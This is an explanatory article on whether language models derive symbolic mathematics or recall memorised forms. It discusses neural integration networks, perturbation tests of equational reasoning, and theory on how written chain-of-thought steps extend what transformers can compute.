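# Symbolic mathematics in large language models: derivation or memorised forms

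## What counts as deriving a result and what counts as recalling it

Symbolic mathematics is the manipulation of expressions in which letters stand for quantities with no fixed value. Adding 17 and 25 is numerical work, while expanding (x + 1)² into x² + 2x + 1, integrating x cos x, or solving an equation of motion for the landing time is symbolic work, and the result holds for every value the letters may take. Computer programs have done much of this work since the 1960s. Large language models, the neural networks behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, now do it too, and *TheoPhysEval* (2026) documents that the strongest of them solve unpublished research calculations in theoretical physics.

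A model can derive a result or recall it, or something close to it, from its training text. A derivation is a chain of steps from the given premises to the result, each licensed by a rule or a stated assumption. A memorised form is an answer, formula or solution template that a model has stored from training text and reproduces or fills in without working it out. The two can look identical on the page. The difference matters when a problem differs slightly from published ones, because a recalled formula may depend on conditions that the new problem does not meet.

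### Expressions, rules and computer algebra

A mathematical expression can be drawn as an expression tree, with operators and functions at the branching points and numbers, constants and variables at the leaves. In 2 + 3 × (5 + 2), the top node is the first plus sign. Its two branches lead to the number 2 and to the multiplication sign, which branches to 3 and to the sum of 5 and 2. Lample and Charton (2019), in *Deep Learning for Symbolic Mathematics*, turn such trees into sequences because the networks they use, like today's language models, take in and produce sequences. They write each operator before what it acts on, so the example becomes + 2 × 3 + 5 2 and needs no brackets.

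A rewrite rule replaces one pattern in a tree with another. Simple examples are x + 0 → x and x × (y + z) → x × y + x × z, where each letter may stand for a whole subtree. The first rule always shortens an expression, while the second usually lengthens it. Several rules may fit the same expression, so a calculation also needs a way of choosing which one to apply. Many rules hold only under certain conditions. For example, replacing √(t²) with t is correct if t is zero or positive but wrong if t is −3.

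A computer algebra system (CAS) is software, such as SymPy or Mathematica, that manipulates expressions by programmed rules. Its operations take and return expression trees. *SymPy* (2016), the developers' account of their system, gives the example of √(t²), which SymPy leaves unchanged until the user declares t to be positive. SymPy's basic equality test returns "false" for (x + 1)² and x² + 2x + 1 because they are different trees, even though they are mathematically equal. The user has to expand the first before the test succeeds. For wide enough classes of expressions, no algorithm can decide equality in every case.

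Computer algebra systems routinely reuse stored results instead of deriving everything from scratch. SymPy, for example, finds integrals by combining general algorithms with lookups in a table of known results. A lookup differs from a guess because the program applies a table entry only where the integrand matches the entry's pattern.

### How a language model writes mathematics

A language model has no such table and no programmed rules of algebra. It works on tokens, which are words, pieces of words, digits or symbols. *On the Notion that Language Models Reason* (Højer, 2025) describes the model as a mapping from the text so far, called the context, to a probability for every possible next token. The software around the model picks one token, adds it to the text and runs the model again. Any knowledge of algebra the model has is in its weights, the numbers adjusted during training.

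Højer holds that the reasoning-like text this loop produces reflects statistical regularities, and that nothing in the process guarantees it is logically consistent. Højer is right that there is no such guarantee, which is a good reason to check a model's algebra. But the text could reflect statistical regularities whether the model recalls its answers or derives them. A mapping from contexts to next tokens could amount to a table of past answers, or it could contain a working procedure for adding fractions, and the loop would look the same from outside.

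A language model produces each token with one run through its network, called a forward pass, which does a fixed amount of computation. In *Measuring AI Reasoning*, Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues (2026) point out that a single pass therefore cannot take extra steps when a problem needs them. Chain of thought, the working that a model writes before its final answer, gets around this limit because each line becomes part of the input for the next. They cite an idealised analysis in which a transformer, the standard network design, can imitate t steps of a Turing machine (the textbook model of a computer) by writing t steps of working. Reasoning models are language models trained to write extended working before they answer; an early example was OpenAI's o1-preview, released in September 2024. Extended working makes long derivations possible, but it can also consist of recalled text.

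### Three meanings of "memorised"

People who disagree about whether models memorise mathematics often mean different things by "memorise". In the narrowest sense, it means storing an answer. A model that has seen the statement "the integral of e^(−x²) over the whole real line is √π" many times can complete it without integrating anything. In *Recite, Reconstruct, Recollect*, Prashanth, Deng and colleagues (2024) count a training passage as memorised only if a model given the first 32 tokens reproduces the next 32 exactly.

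Stored answers cannot cover all of symbolic mathematics, because there are too many expressions. Lample and Charton count those that use only the four arithmetic operations and eleven possible leaves (the variable x and ten small integers). The number of expressions containing n operations is C × 4ⁿ × 11ⁿ⁺¹, where C is the number of tree shapes of that size. This gives about 76 billion expressions for five operations and about 5 × 10²¹ for ten. Many of these expressions are equal to one another, and most are of no interest. Examinations and test sets draw on a small, widely published subset, and stored answers could cover much of it.

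More broadly, recall can mean filling the slots of a stored template with new symbols. The rule that the integral of xⁿ is xⁿ⁺¹/(n + 1) for n ≠ −1 can serve as a template, and so can a plan such as "set the kinetic energy gained equal to the potential energy lost and solve for the speed". Prashanth and colleagues describe the same thing in ordinary text and call it reconstruction. One of their examples is the numbered list "23: 0xf1, 24: 0xf2, 25: 0xf3", which a model can continue perfectly even if that exact list never appeared in its training data. Filling a template can likewise produce a formula that nobody has printed before.

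Both kinds of storage bear on contamination, the presence of test problems or their answers in a model's training data. Nwadike and colleagues distinguish training data that contain the test items, or near copies, from data that contain many other problems of the same type. A model that has seen three school word problems may still have to reason through the fourth, but they suggest that after ten thousand it may only need to complete a pattern. Deleting the test items from the training data would remove the stored answers but leave the templates.

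In the broadest sense, recall includes applying memorised rules. François Chollet, who created the ARC-AGI reasoning tests, describes a language model in ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* as a store of millions of small programs that works by "memorize, fetch, apply". Chollet added that such a system cannot adapt to novelty. That claim is about whether the stored programs can combine in new ways, and his description of storage does not depend on it.

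A trained human has stored rules too. Students learn integration by parts and change of variable, and they learn that neither is sure to work on a given integral. They also learn to spot patterns. Lample and Charton give the example of an integrand of the form yy′/√(y² + 1), which suggests that the answer will contain √(y² + 1). A student who notices this can write down that candidate and differentiate it to recover the integrand. The student found the candidate from memory but justified it with the rules of differentiation, so the result is a valid derivation. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) goes further and argues that people, like language models, rely on pattern matching in everyday causal reasoning because it suits the problems they usually face. The paper allows that training and written aids help people with formal problems, so its argument lends only modest support to any claim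 about mathematics.

Whether a solver derives a result or recalls it thus depends on what it has stored and how general each stored item is. A stored answer serves one question, while a template serves a family of questions. The product rule does little by itself, but it combines with other rules to reach results that the solver never stored. Stored answers and templates can also carry hidden assumptions, because a finished formula need not show the conditions used to derive it. For Nwadike and colleagues, reasoning requires more than stored rules. The solver must choose each step in light of the last one and stop when it reaches the goal. By that standard, blindly following a fixed recipe is not reasoning, though the lines it produces may still form a valid derivation.

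### An example: how far a thrown ball travels

When someone throws a ball at speed v and at an angle θ above the horizontal, and air resistance is negligible, the familiar formula for the horizontal distance it covers is v² sin(2θ)/g, where g is the acceleration due to gravity. OpenStax's *4.3 Projectile Motion*, a section of a free university textbook, derives this formula and states that it is valid only if the ball starts and lands on the same level surface. The formula doesn't show this condition because it contains no term for height.

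Now suppose the thrower stands on a platform at height h above the ground where the ball lands. The derivation starts at a more basic level, with the equations of motion.

1. The horizontal distance after time t is x = (v cosθ)t.
2. The height after time t is y = h + (v sinθ)t − ½gt².
3. The ball lands when y = 0, which gives a quadratic equation for t.
4. The solutions are t = (v sinθ ± √(v² sin²θ + 2gh))/g. The square root is larger than v sinθ, so the minus sign gives a time before the throw, and only the plus sign makes sense.
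5. Putting this time into the first equation gives the range, (v cosθ/g)(v sinθ + √(v² sin²θ + 2gh)).

With v = 10 m/s, θ = 45°, h = 5 m and g rounded to 10 m/s², the familiar formula gives a range of 10 m. In the derived formula, v sinθ and v cosθ are both about 7.07 m/s and the square root is about 12.25 m/s, so the ball stays in the air for 1.93 seconds and travels 13.66 m. A model that answered 10 m would be making a strong-prior error, which is a wrong answer that comes from using a familiar formula or convention instead of the one the problem requires. Setting h to zero in the derived formula gives the familiar one, which is a quick check on the algebra.

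The fourth step shows why each line needs its own justification. In a worked example from OpenStax, a tennis player hits a ball at 30 m/s and 45°, and a spectator catches it on its way down, 10 m above the point where it was hit. The quadratic equation now has solutions of 0.54 and 3.79 seconds. Both are positive, so the rule "throw away the negative time" no longer determines which to use. The later time is right because the ball is falling when it is caught.

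An answer of 13.66 m would not show that a model had derived it, because the formula for a raised launch is also in print. *Throwing and jumping for maximum horizontal range* gives it for the shot put as (v² sin(2θ)/2g)[1 + √(1 + 2gh/(v² sin²θ))], and *A Simple General Solution for Maximal Horizontal Range of Projectile Motion* gives a third arrangement of the same quantities. All three are different expression trees for the same function and yield 13.66 m, so a model that had stored any of them could have filled in the numbers.

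### Signs that separate the cases

A single answer gives little evidence of whether a model derived or recalled it, so researchers compare the model's answers across many related problems. They often start with an original, called the seed problem, and make controlled changes to it, called perturbations, to test whether a model that solved the original still succeeds. The mildest perturbation changes only the notation. If the speed is renamed q and the angle β, every line of the derivation above still holds, but a model that has memorised a particular string of symbols may fail. Solving the renamed problem does not prove that the model derived the answer, because it could have put the new letters into a memorised template.

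Changing the content of a problem, as when the thrower climbs onto a platform, is a harder test of a memorised template. According to *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (2026), when a small edit changes a question's meaning, a model that relies on memory should tend to repeat the old answer, while a model that reasons should change it. When a paraphrase preserves the meaning, the reasoning model should keep its answer, but the memorising model may fail. However, the altered problem may also have a published answer that a model could recall, as the shot put example shows.

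Problem length helps distinguish derivation from recall, because the rules of algebra apply however long a calculation is, while stored answers don't cover expressions longer than those in the training text. But a solver that follows rules with occasional slips also does worse on long problems. If it gets each step right 99 per cent of the time and its slips are independent, it gets all of a hundred steps right only about 37 per cent of the time.

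The written working is more direct evidence. A faithful derivation is written working that supports the final answer given with it. The quadratic equation above supports 13.66 m, but the level-ground formula followed by "13.66 m" would not. Nwadike and colleagues distinguish whether the steps are valid from whether the model relied on them. To test reliance, they suggest changing a step that ought to matter and seeing whether the answer changes too. Valid working alone doesn't show that the model derived the result, since textbooks print derivations beside their formulas and a model can recall both together.

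If a problem's answer did not exist anywhere when the model was trained, a model that solves it cannot have recalled the answer, but it may still have applied a memorised template.

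## Specialist networks trained on integrals and equations

Researchers can rarely check whether a general language model's training text included a given integral, because the text is enormous and companies seldom publish it. Some have avoided this problem by training small networks on mathematics they generated themselves. They know every training example, so they can compare a network's failures with the data it was trained on.

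### Three ways to generate integrals

The best-known of these networks is the one that Lample and Charton trained to read a function and write its integral. It treats integration like translation between languages. The function goes in as a sequence in prefix notation and the integral comes out as another, with no working in between. Training it took millions of solved problems, which Lample and Charton generated in three ways:

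- Forward generation makes a random function and gives it to a computer algebra system to integrate. It keeps only the functions that the system can solve.
- Backward generation makes a random function and differentiates it. The derivative becomes the problem and the original function the answer. Starting from x + sin x + tan x, for example, it gives the problem cos x + tan²x + 2. Differentiation is quick and always possible.
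- Generation by parts builds new integrals from known ones. If the integral of sin x is already in the collection, the rule for integration by parts gives the integral of x cos x as x sin x + cos x.

They generated 20 million pairs of functions and integrals by the forward method, 40 million by the backward method and 20 million by integration by parts. The random functions had up to 15 operators, which allows about 10³⁴ expressions by their count.

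They scored an answer by differentiating it and using SymPy to compare the result with the original function. The network could give up to 50 candidates, and a problem counted as solved if any of them was correct. A network trained on backward data solved 98.4 per cent of new backward problems with its first candidate and 99.7 per cent with 50. On a sample of 500 such problems, Mathematica solved 84.0 per cent with a limit of 30 seconds each and 84.6 per cent with three minutes. Mathematica failed to integrate (16x³ − 42x² + 2x)/√(−16x⁸ + 112x⁷ − 204x⁶ + 28x⁵ − x⁴ + 1), for example, while the network's first candidate was the correct integral, arcsin(4x⁴ − 14x³ + x²). The polynomial under the root is 1 − (4x⁴ − 14x³ + x²)² multiplied out, and Mathematica could do the integral when the polynomial was written in that form.

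Scores fell sharply when the test problems came from a different generator than the training data. A network trained only on forward data solved 17.2 per cent of backward problems, even with 50 candidate answers. One trained only on backward data solved 27.5 per cent of forward problems and failed on functions as simple as x⁵ sin x. Lample and Charton attribute this to expression length. Backward problems average 70 tokens and their answers 21, while forward problems average 19 tokens and their answers 50. A network trained only on backward data learns that integration makes expressions shorter, which is usually false for forward problems.

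They attribute the drop to how they made the data, and more varied data did largely remove it. Adding by-parts examples raised the backward-trained network's score on forward problems to 56.1 per cent, and adding forward examples as well raised it to 94.3 per cent. But the rules of integration are the same whether or not the answer is longer than the question, so a solver that relied on them would not have needed examples of both kinds.

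But stored answers cannot explain all the network's results. The forward-trained network integrated some functions that SymPy could not, including x²(tan²x + 1) + 2x tan x + 1, whose integral is x² tan x + x. SymPy had supplied all the answers in that network's training data, so this integral could not have been among them. The network may have learned to recognise the product rule in reverse, which would be a template in the sense used above.

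### How much the test set favoured the network

Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, called the result impressive but argued in *The Use of Deep Learning for Symbolic Integration* (Davis, 2019) that the comparison with Mathematica was unfair. Every test problem in that comparison came from the backward generator. The network had therefore beaten Mathematica at finding short integrals of very long functions, which Mathematica's developers had little reason to work on. Every answer was also an elementary function, meaning one built from arithmetic, roots, exponentials, logarithms and trigonometric functions. Mathematica searches a larger space that includes special functions, such as Bessel functions.

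Davis also listed problems that the generators would almost never produce. The integral of sin²(e^(eˣ)) + cos²(e^(eˣ)) is x plus a constant, because the two squares add to 1. Charton told Davis that the system did not simplify its input and could not have solved such problems. Davis argued that it also could not handle 1/(x² + a²), because its training data had no symbolic constants. The network always writes an answer, even for functions that have no elementary integral. A program can reject wrong answers by differentiating them, but Davis noted that this takes a powerful simplifier when the expressions are long.

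Later results support the point about the test set. *Symbolic integration by integrating learning models with different strengths and weaknesses* (2021) reports that, on a different set of problems, Mathematica solved 98.30 per cent and a combination of eight networks solved 99.79 per cent. The gap was about 1.5 points, compared with about 15 on the earlier set.

Davis compared the network to the "worst possible student in a calculus class", who has learned no rules but, after 80 million examples, has a feeling for what integrals look like. How far that is true depends partly on how closely the test problems resembled the training problems. In *Can Neural Networks Learn Symbolic Rewriting?*, Piotrowski, Urban and colleagues (2019) replaced every number in both sets with the same placeholder and ignored signs. They then found that 76 per cent of the by-parts test problems matched a training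 problem, as did 65 per cent of the forward ones and 25 per cent of the backward ones. So for most by-parts and forward problems, the network had already seen an expression that differed at most in its numbers and signs.

That overlap can't account for the backward results. Three-quarters of those test problems had no match, and the network could not have scored 99.7 per cent without solving nearly all of them. The count also treats 1/(x² + 1) and 1/(x² − 1) as a match, although the first integrates to an arctangent and the second to a logarithm. Still, a high score on the by-parts or forward problems is weak evidence that the network could handle a new kind of integral.

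### Solved integrals with missed neighbours

Welleck, West and colleagues (2021), in *Symbolic Brittleness in Sequence Models*, tested the network on much simpler problems. They used the version Lample and Charton had released, which was trained on all three kinds of data. They reasoned that if the network had learned a rule, it should solve every problem the rule covers. It often solved one problem but failed on a very similar one.

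| Function | Correct integral | Network's first answer |
|---|---|---|
| 30 cos(39x) | (10/13) sin(39x) | (10/13) sin(39x) |
| 17 cos(83x) | (17/83) sin(83x) | (1/17) sin(83x) |
| 26x⁴² | (26/43)x⁴³ | (26/43)x⁴³ |
| 88x⁴² | (88/43)x⁴³ | 8x⁴³ |

Both wrong answers have the right form but the wrong coefficient. Welleck and colleagues tested 1,000 pairs of whole-number coefficients up to 100 for each of several basic functions. For functions of the form k₁ cos(k₂x), the network's first answer was wrong in 28.2 per cent of cases, and none of its best 50 candidates was right in 10.6 per cent. It made no errors on k₁ ln(k₂x), whose integral is k₁x(ln(k₂x) − 1), because it only had to copy the two coefficients into a fixed form. To integrate the cosine, it had to divide one coefficient by the other and reduce the fraction. The network had apparently learned the templates well but this arithmetic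 only in part.

The network also had trouble with sums. The integral of a sum is the sum of the integrals, so a solver that can integrate two functions should be able to integrate their sum. The network correctly integrated x²⁰⁹ and x⁷⁶⁴ separately, but for x²⁰⁹ + x⁷⁶⁴ it answered x²⁰⁵/205. When Welleck and colleagues added pairs of powers that it had integrated correctly, its first answer was wrong 84.9 per cent of the time. The exponents ran up to 1,000, and numbers above 100 were rare in the training data. A fairer test used sums of problems from the network's own validation set, kept within the lengths seen in training. The error rate was 15.0 per cent for sums of two problems and 79.2 per cent for sums of four.

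The researchers wrote a genetic algorithm, a search that imitates breeding and selection, to find failures they had not thought of. It starts from a few seed problems, changes parts of their expression trees at random, runs the network on the new problems and keeps those that the network fails. It then groups the failures by similarity and picks seeds from different groups for the next round, so that the search does not keep finding the same mistake. The network could integrate 2x⁴² + 21, but a search that started from simple polynomials found that it failed on 2x⁴² + 22. The same search found that the network could not integrate the constant −104. Instead of −104x, it gave x² + 2x − (x + 25)², which simplifies to −48x − 625.

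Welleck and colleagues tested whether failures on simple functions occurred because the search missed correct answers that had high probability under the network. They collected 500 candidates per problem. When none was correct, the network gave its first candidate a probability of about 94 per cent on average, and all 500 together covered more than 99 per cent. A better search could therefore only have found answers to which the network gave very low probability. Checking more candidates did help on the simplest problems, where SymPy could pick out the correct answer from hundreds of candidates. Failures for one type of function fell from about 30 per cent to 3 per cent.

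This pattern of failures suggests that the network neither recalls whole answers nor applies a general rule. Few of the problems it solved can have been in the training data with exactly those numbers, and a general rule for cosines would work for 17 and 83 as well as for 30 and 39. Welleck and colleagues suggest that even a huge random sample contains few examples of each type, such as k₁ cos(k₂x), and that many procedures fit those few. Training can then produce a complicated procedure that happens to work for most of them.

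### Better data and networks that choose steps

One response was to generate better data. In *Generating Elementary Integrable Expressions*, Barket, England and Gerhard (2023) worked backwards from the Risch algorithm, a classical procedure that decides whether a function has an elementary integral and, if so, finds it. Their generator builds functions that meet the algorithm's conditions, so each has an elementary integral, and its settings control the lengths of problem and answer. For testing, Barket and colleagues point to 8,174 elementary integrals from the test suite of the computer algebra system Maple. The suite grew partly out of users' requests and bug reports, so it reflects what people want to integrate, but it is far too small to train on.

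Better generators have not solved the problem. *A Survey on the Use of Machine Learning within Computer Algebra* (Shafiq, England and Zaidi, 2026) describes a network that chooses which of Maple's integration methods to try. Its developers trained it on data from Lample and Charton's generators and two newer ones, but it did not beat Maple's fixed order of methods on independent problems. The survey also finds that the field still has no agreed set of test integrals.

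In most of the work that Shafiq and colleagues review, the network now makes a choice inside a conventional algorithm instead of producing the answer, and the algorithm guarantees the result. In a system by Vaibhav Sharma and colleagues, a network suggests the next integration rule and SymPy applies it. SymPy rejects any rule that does not fit, so a bad suggestion wastes time but cannot produce a wrong integral. The developers report that SymPy needed about a sixth as many steps with the network's help. Such a system produces a derivation in the full sense, even if the network picks each rule by pattern matching.

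### Derivations generated one step at a time

A network that writes only the final integral leaves no working to inspect. Meadows, Valentino and Freitas (2023), in *Controlling Equational Reasoning in Large Language Models with Prompt Interventions*, asked models for all the equations between a set of premises and a goal. They generated the training and test problems with a computer algebra system, as follows:

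1. The program writes a starting equation, using symbols from a list of 155 that are typical of physics and applied mathematics.
2. It picks an operation at random, such as adding a term, differentiating, integrating or substituting.
3. It picks one of the equations written so far and, if the operation needs one, a second ingredient such as a variable or another equation.
4. It applies the operation and adds the resulting equation to the list, with a note of how it got there.
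5. It repeats steps 2 to 4 until the derivation is long enough. The last equation becomes the goal.

Further checks remove equations that are not needed to reach the goal. The model receives the premises, the goal and sometimes an intermediate result, and has to write the derivation without the notes. In one problem, the premises are q(a) = eᵃ and G(a) = −eᵃ + dq/da, and the goal is e^(G(a)) = 1. Differentiating the first premise gives dq/da = eᵃ, so the two terms in G(a) cancel. This gives G(a) = 0 and hence e^(G(a)) = 1.

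Meadows and colleagues fine-tuned several versions of T5, a small language model from Google, which means that they trained it further on about 15,000 of these derivations. The largest version, FLAN-T5-Large, has 770 million parameters. They compared these models with general models of the time, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which received no extra training but saw five worked examples in the prompt. They then altered the test problems in four ways:

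- Renaming replaced the symbols with Greek letters outside the training vocabulary.
- Swapping exchanged the two sides of every equation, so that E = n + x became n + x = E. In the training derivations, premises had the function on the left.
- A new goal replaced the final equation with another that followed from the equation before it.
- Step removal deleted the results of derivatives and integrals from the prompt, so the model had to work them out.

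The table compares two ways of scoring the answers. ROUGE automatically measures how much a model's text overlaps with a reference derivation. The other score is the percentage of derivations that human graders accepted, out of 50 for each model and version.

| Version of the problems | FLAN-T5-Large, ROUGE | FLAN-T5-Large, human | GPT-4, ROUGE | GPT-4, human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 91.2 | 98 | 82.8 | 98 |
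| Renaming | 85.1 | 68 | 81.6 | 96 |
| Swapping | 87.9 | 62 | 80.9 | 92 |
| New goal | 90.4 | 92 | 82.1 | 100 |
| Step removal | 80.7 | 76 | 75.6 | 80 |

The small model scored higher than GPT-4 on ROUGE for every version of the problems, and swapping lowered its ROUGE score by little more than three points. The graders found the two models equal on the original problems and GPT-4 better on all the altered ones, and they failed 19 of the small model's 50 derivations after swapping. Text overlap is a poor guide to whether algebra is correct, because one wrong sign can invalidate a derivation while leaving nearly all of its text unchanged, and a correct derivation that takes a different route may share much less text with the reference.

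The graders allowed skipped steps, repeated equations and correct but irrelevant equations. They failed a derivation if its equations contradicted each other, if it misapplied an operation or if it never reached the goal. GPT-4 failed only once on the original problems, when it added a variable to both sides of an equation and later treated the same variable as the constant of integration. A program that only compares text would not flag this error.

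The small model's mistakes closely reflected its training data. A new goal that called for the same kinds of operation as in training did little harm to its performance. After the sides of the equations were swapped, it often wrote equations with the same expression on both sides, such as x = x. Meadows and colleagues counted 2 of these on the original problems and 26 on the swapped ones. The swap changes nothing mathematically, so the model's algebra depended on how the training equations were laid out.

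### From specialist networks to general models

GPT-4 lost one derivation in 50 to renaming and three to swapping, too few to say much about either. It might have learned rules that do not depend on layout, or its training text might have contained equations written both ways round and in every common alphabet. The experiment cannot distinguish these explanations, because Meadows and colleagues knew what they had added to T5's training but not what GPT-4 was trained on. Step removal had a larger effect. GPT-4 failed ten derivations instead of one when it had to work out the derivatives and integrals itself, which suggests that some of its success on the original problems depended on having those results in the prompt.

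Another reason for caution is that the integration network had to produce its whole answer without intermediate steps. *Learning neuro-symbolic convergent term rewriting systems* (Petruzzellis, Testolin and Sperduti, 2025) describes a network that must work in steps. One part finds a piece of the formula that is ready to simplify, such as (15 + 5), a second calculates its value, and a third replaces the piece with 20. The cycle repeats until only the answer is left. The designers fixed the order of the steps, and the network learned from examples what each part should do. After training on simpler formulas, it could solve more complex ones in logic, list operations, arithmetic and basic algebra.

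In that comparison the specialist clearly outperformed GPT-4o, a general model, and matched or outperformed o1-preview, an early reasoning model. Long written working may explain part of o1-preview's advantage over GPT-4o, though the two models also differed in their training. Both are now old, and neither their error rates nor those of the integration network can be applied to the models that solved the research calculations in *TheoPhysEval*. With those models too, there is a risk that near-perfect scores on familiar problems come from a learned procedure that fails on closely related ones. Whether a model learns such a procedure or a sequence of reusable steps depends partly on whether its training examples show the steps.

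## When training teaches steps and when it teaches whole answers

Writing out its working can help a network in two ways. It lets the network do calculations too long for a single forward pass, and it breaks long problems into small steps that many problems share, so the network can learn from fewer examples. Computer scientists have proved theorems about both effects.

### What written steps add to a transformer

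A transformer has a fixed number of layers, so although each layer can do a lot of work in parallel, a single forward pass can do only a limited number of operations one after another. In *Towards Revealing the Mystery behind Chain of Thought*, Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2023) studied how this limit affects two basic tasks, evaluating an expression with brackets and the four arithmetic operations, and solving a set of linear equations with as many unknowns as equations. They avoided rounding by using arithmetic modulo a prime number, which involves only finitely many numbers.

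They first proved a limit on networks that answer immediately. If the number of layers is fixed and the width grows no faster than some polynomial in the size of the problem, such as its square or cube, then at some problem size no such network can answer every problem correctly. The difficulty comes from how much of the arithmetic has to happen in sequence, rather than from the total amount.

The proof assumes that two classes of problems, TC⁰ and NC¹, are different. TC⁰ contains the problems that circuits of fixed depth and polynomial size can solve using gates that take a majority vote over any number of inputs. NC¹ contains the problems that circuits can solve using gates with at most two inputs, where the depth may grow with the logarithm of the input length. Most specialists believe that the classes differ, but nobody had proved it when Feng and colleagues wrote. AI has since settled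 several old questions in theoretical computer science, but this one is not the subject of any of the 40 groups of results in the field that *OpenAI Math* (2026) lists for 7 October.

Transformers can overcome this limit by writing out their working. Feng and colleagues constructed a five-layer transformer that evaluates expressions one operation at a time, and a four-layer one that solves linear equations by eliminating one unknown at each step. Neither needs more or wider layers for longer problems, because the number of operations it can do in sequence grows with the length of its working.

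Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, studied how many intermediate steps a transformer needs to solve different kinds of problems. The table gives their results for an input of n tokens, again assuming that the standard complexity classes are distinct.

| Tokens of working | What a transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ |
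| Proportional to log n | At most the problems that a computer can solve with memory proportional to log n |
| Proportional to n | Everything a finite-state machine can do, and some harder problems |
| Any polynomial in n | Exactly the problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time |

A finite-state machine reads symbols one at a time and stores only its current state, which is one of a fixed set. A transformer that answers immediately cannot imitate all such machines, but one that writes down the state after each symbol can. The positive results assume idealised features, such as attention that ignores all but a chosen set of earlier tokens and weights those equally. According to *Encoder-Decoder Transformers* (2026), Li and colleagues proved that written steps also let networks that store numbers with fixed precision solve serial problems that would otherwise need proportionally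 more layers.

So a model that always answers immediately cannot have a method that works for expressions of every length. It might have one that works for short expressions, because the theorems do not specify the length at which errors must begin.

Merrill and Sabharwal caution that their positive results concern what a transformer could compute with the right weights, and training may not find those weights. Feng and colleagues had already tested whether training works on similar tasks, using small networks and a million examples for each task and level of difficulty. Three-layer networks trained on worked solutions became almost perfect, even on sets of five equations whose solutions ran to about 500 tokens. Networks with up to five layers trained only on the answers did much worse.

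*CoT is Not True Reasoning*, a theoretical paper from 2025, gives a more sceptical account of such successes, arguing that chain of thought works by constraining a model to imitate patterns of reasoning from its training data. But whether imitation can produce new derivations depends largely on the size of the pieces the model has learned. A model that imitates single valid steps can combine them, like stored rules, into derivations that no training example contained, while one that imitates only whole solutions cannot.

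### Working as a path through short contexts

In *The Dichotomy Between Pattern Recognition and Step-by-Step Reasoning*, Nadgir, Balasubramanian and Chaudhari (2026) measure training examples by c, the number of recent tokens that each token depends on. They argue that a model learns to reason step by step when c is small, but falls back on matching the whole problem to similar ones when c is large.

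If a language has only two tokens, 0 and 1, and the next token depends on the last two, so c = 2, there are four possible contexts: 00, 01, 10 and 11. A de Bruijn graph has a dot for each context and an arrow for each token that could come next. From 01, writing 1 gives 011, which ends in 11, so an arrow runs from 01 to 11. Writing 0 leads to 10. Each dot has two outgoing arrows, called edges, so the graph has eight edges in all. Any piece of written working is a path along them.

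Some paths never end, such as the one that alternates between 01 and 10. Nadgir and colleagues therefore order the contexts, mark some as starts and some as answers, and keep only the edges that point forward and lie on a route from a start to an answer. With 00 as the start and 11 as the answer, the only remaining path is 00 → 01 → 11, which spells 0011.

In algebra, the recent context might be the current equation. A solver that has reached 2x = 20 should divide both sides by 2, regardless of how it got there. Nadgir and colleagues call such a context a state.

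### Why a few steps can cover many solutions

A larger example shows the advantage of learning edges. Suppose a calculation has 20 stages, each with two possible intermediate results, and either result can follow either result of the stage before. There are 2²⁰ paths, or just over a million, between one starting point and one final answer, but only 80 edges: two from the start, four between each pair of neighbouring stages and two into the answer. A solver that knows these 80 edges can follow any of the million paths, including those it has never seen.

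Nadgir and colleagues proved a bound on how many examples this takes. Let |E| be the number of edges, and suppose the training examples are complete paths chosen at random. P_ε is the average number of examples needed before the edges seen so far are enough to build a fraction 1 − ε of all paths. The bound is

P_ε ≤ |E|/ε.

For 95 per cent of the paths in the example, ε is 0.05, so the average number of random examples needed is at most 80/0.05 = 1,600. A few dozen would be enough, because every edge lies on at least a quarter of the paths.

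The bound works because missing a rare edge affects fewer paths. If an edge lies on a fraction p of all paths, it takes 1/p examples on average to see it, but until then only a fraction p of the paths is missing. The two effects cancel, so a rare edge adds no more to the bound than a common one.

A graph can have far fewer edges than paths, because another stage adds a few edges but multiplies the number of paths. For a vocabulary of V tokens, Nadgir and colleagues describe graphs with at most V^c(V + 1)/2 edges. The number of paths is at least the sum of C(V − 2m, t)^c for t from 0 to V − 2m. Here C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a, and m is a small whole number that limits how many starts and answers there can be. With V = 20, c = 2 and m = 2, the graph has at most 4,200 edges and at least 601 million paths.

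Short examples can cover every edge. Writing c new tokens replaces the whole context, so in these graphs any edge can be reached from some start in at most c steps. Crossing the edge takes one step and reaching an answer takes at most c more, so every edge lies on a path of at most 2c + 1 steps. With the same numbers, that is five steps, while the longest path has at least 34. A network that learned all the edges from short solutions would therefore have learned every step needed for much longer ones.

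Several assumptions limit these theorems. The bound on examples assumes that every path is equally likely, but textbooks repeat some derivations many times and never print others. The results on path numbers and short examples hold for one ordering of the contexts, with few starts and answers. Finally, an edge counts as covered once it has appeared in training, even though a network may not have learned it.

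The theorems also treat every different string as a separate context, so 2x = 20 and 2x = 22 are unrelated. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and a context of 70, the formula allows more than 10³⁵⁴ edges. No training set could contain that many, so a model that does well on real algebra must either encounter far fewer contexts or treat similar ones alike. The theorems explain how known steps combine, but not how a model learns a general rule for a single step.

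### Learning from a tiny share of the paths

Nadgir and colleagues tested the theory by training transformers with about 800,000 parameters on paths through artificial graphs. The number of examples needed rose in proportion to the number of edges, at about seven per edge. In the most extreme case, a network was trained on only about one in a hundred billion of the possible paths and still learned more than 95 per cent of them, so it could not have stored them all whole. However, the standard was lenient, since a path counted as learned if the network gave it more than a tenth of the probability it would have if all paths were equally likely.

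The researchers then disguised the paths with a code that replaced tokens with other tokens and changed every 4, 8 or 16 tokens. The networks needed more examples to learn the disguised paths, roughly in line with the larger number of edges in the disguised text. Every path used the same codes, so a network that worked them out would have needed no extra examples. These networks had learned the disguised steps and missed the simpler structure that the codes hid. The small T5 models that failed when Meadows and colleagues swapped the sides of equations had a similar weakness.

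### Solving equations with and without the current equation

For a test on algebra, Nadgir and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small language model from Alibaba, on 50,000 equations and word problems with whole-number solutions. One was −4(2x + 13) + 10 = −122. Some versions of the model learned to write only the operations:

1. Subtract 10 from both sides.
2. Divide both sides by −4.
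3. Subtract 13 from both sides.
4. Divide both sides by 2.

The answer, 10, followed immediately. Other versions also learned to write out the current equation at regular intervals, from after every operation to after every seventh. A version that wrote out the equation every time gave −4(2x + 13) = −132 after the first operation, then 2x + 13 = 33, 2x = 20 and x = 10.

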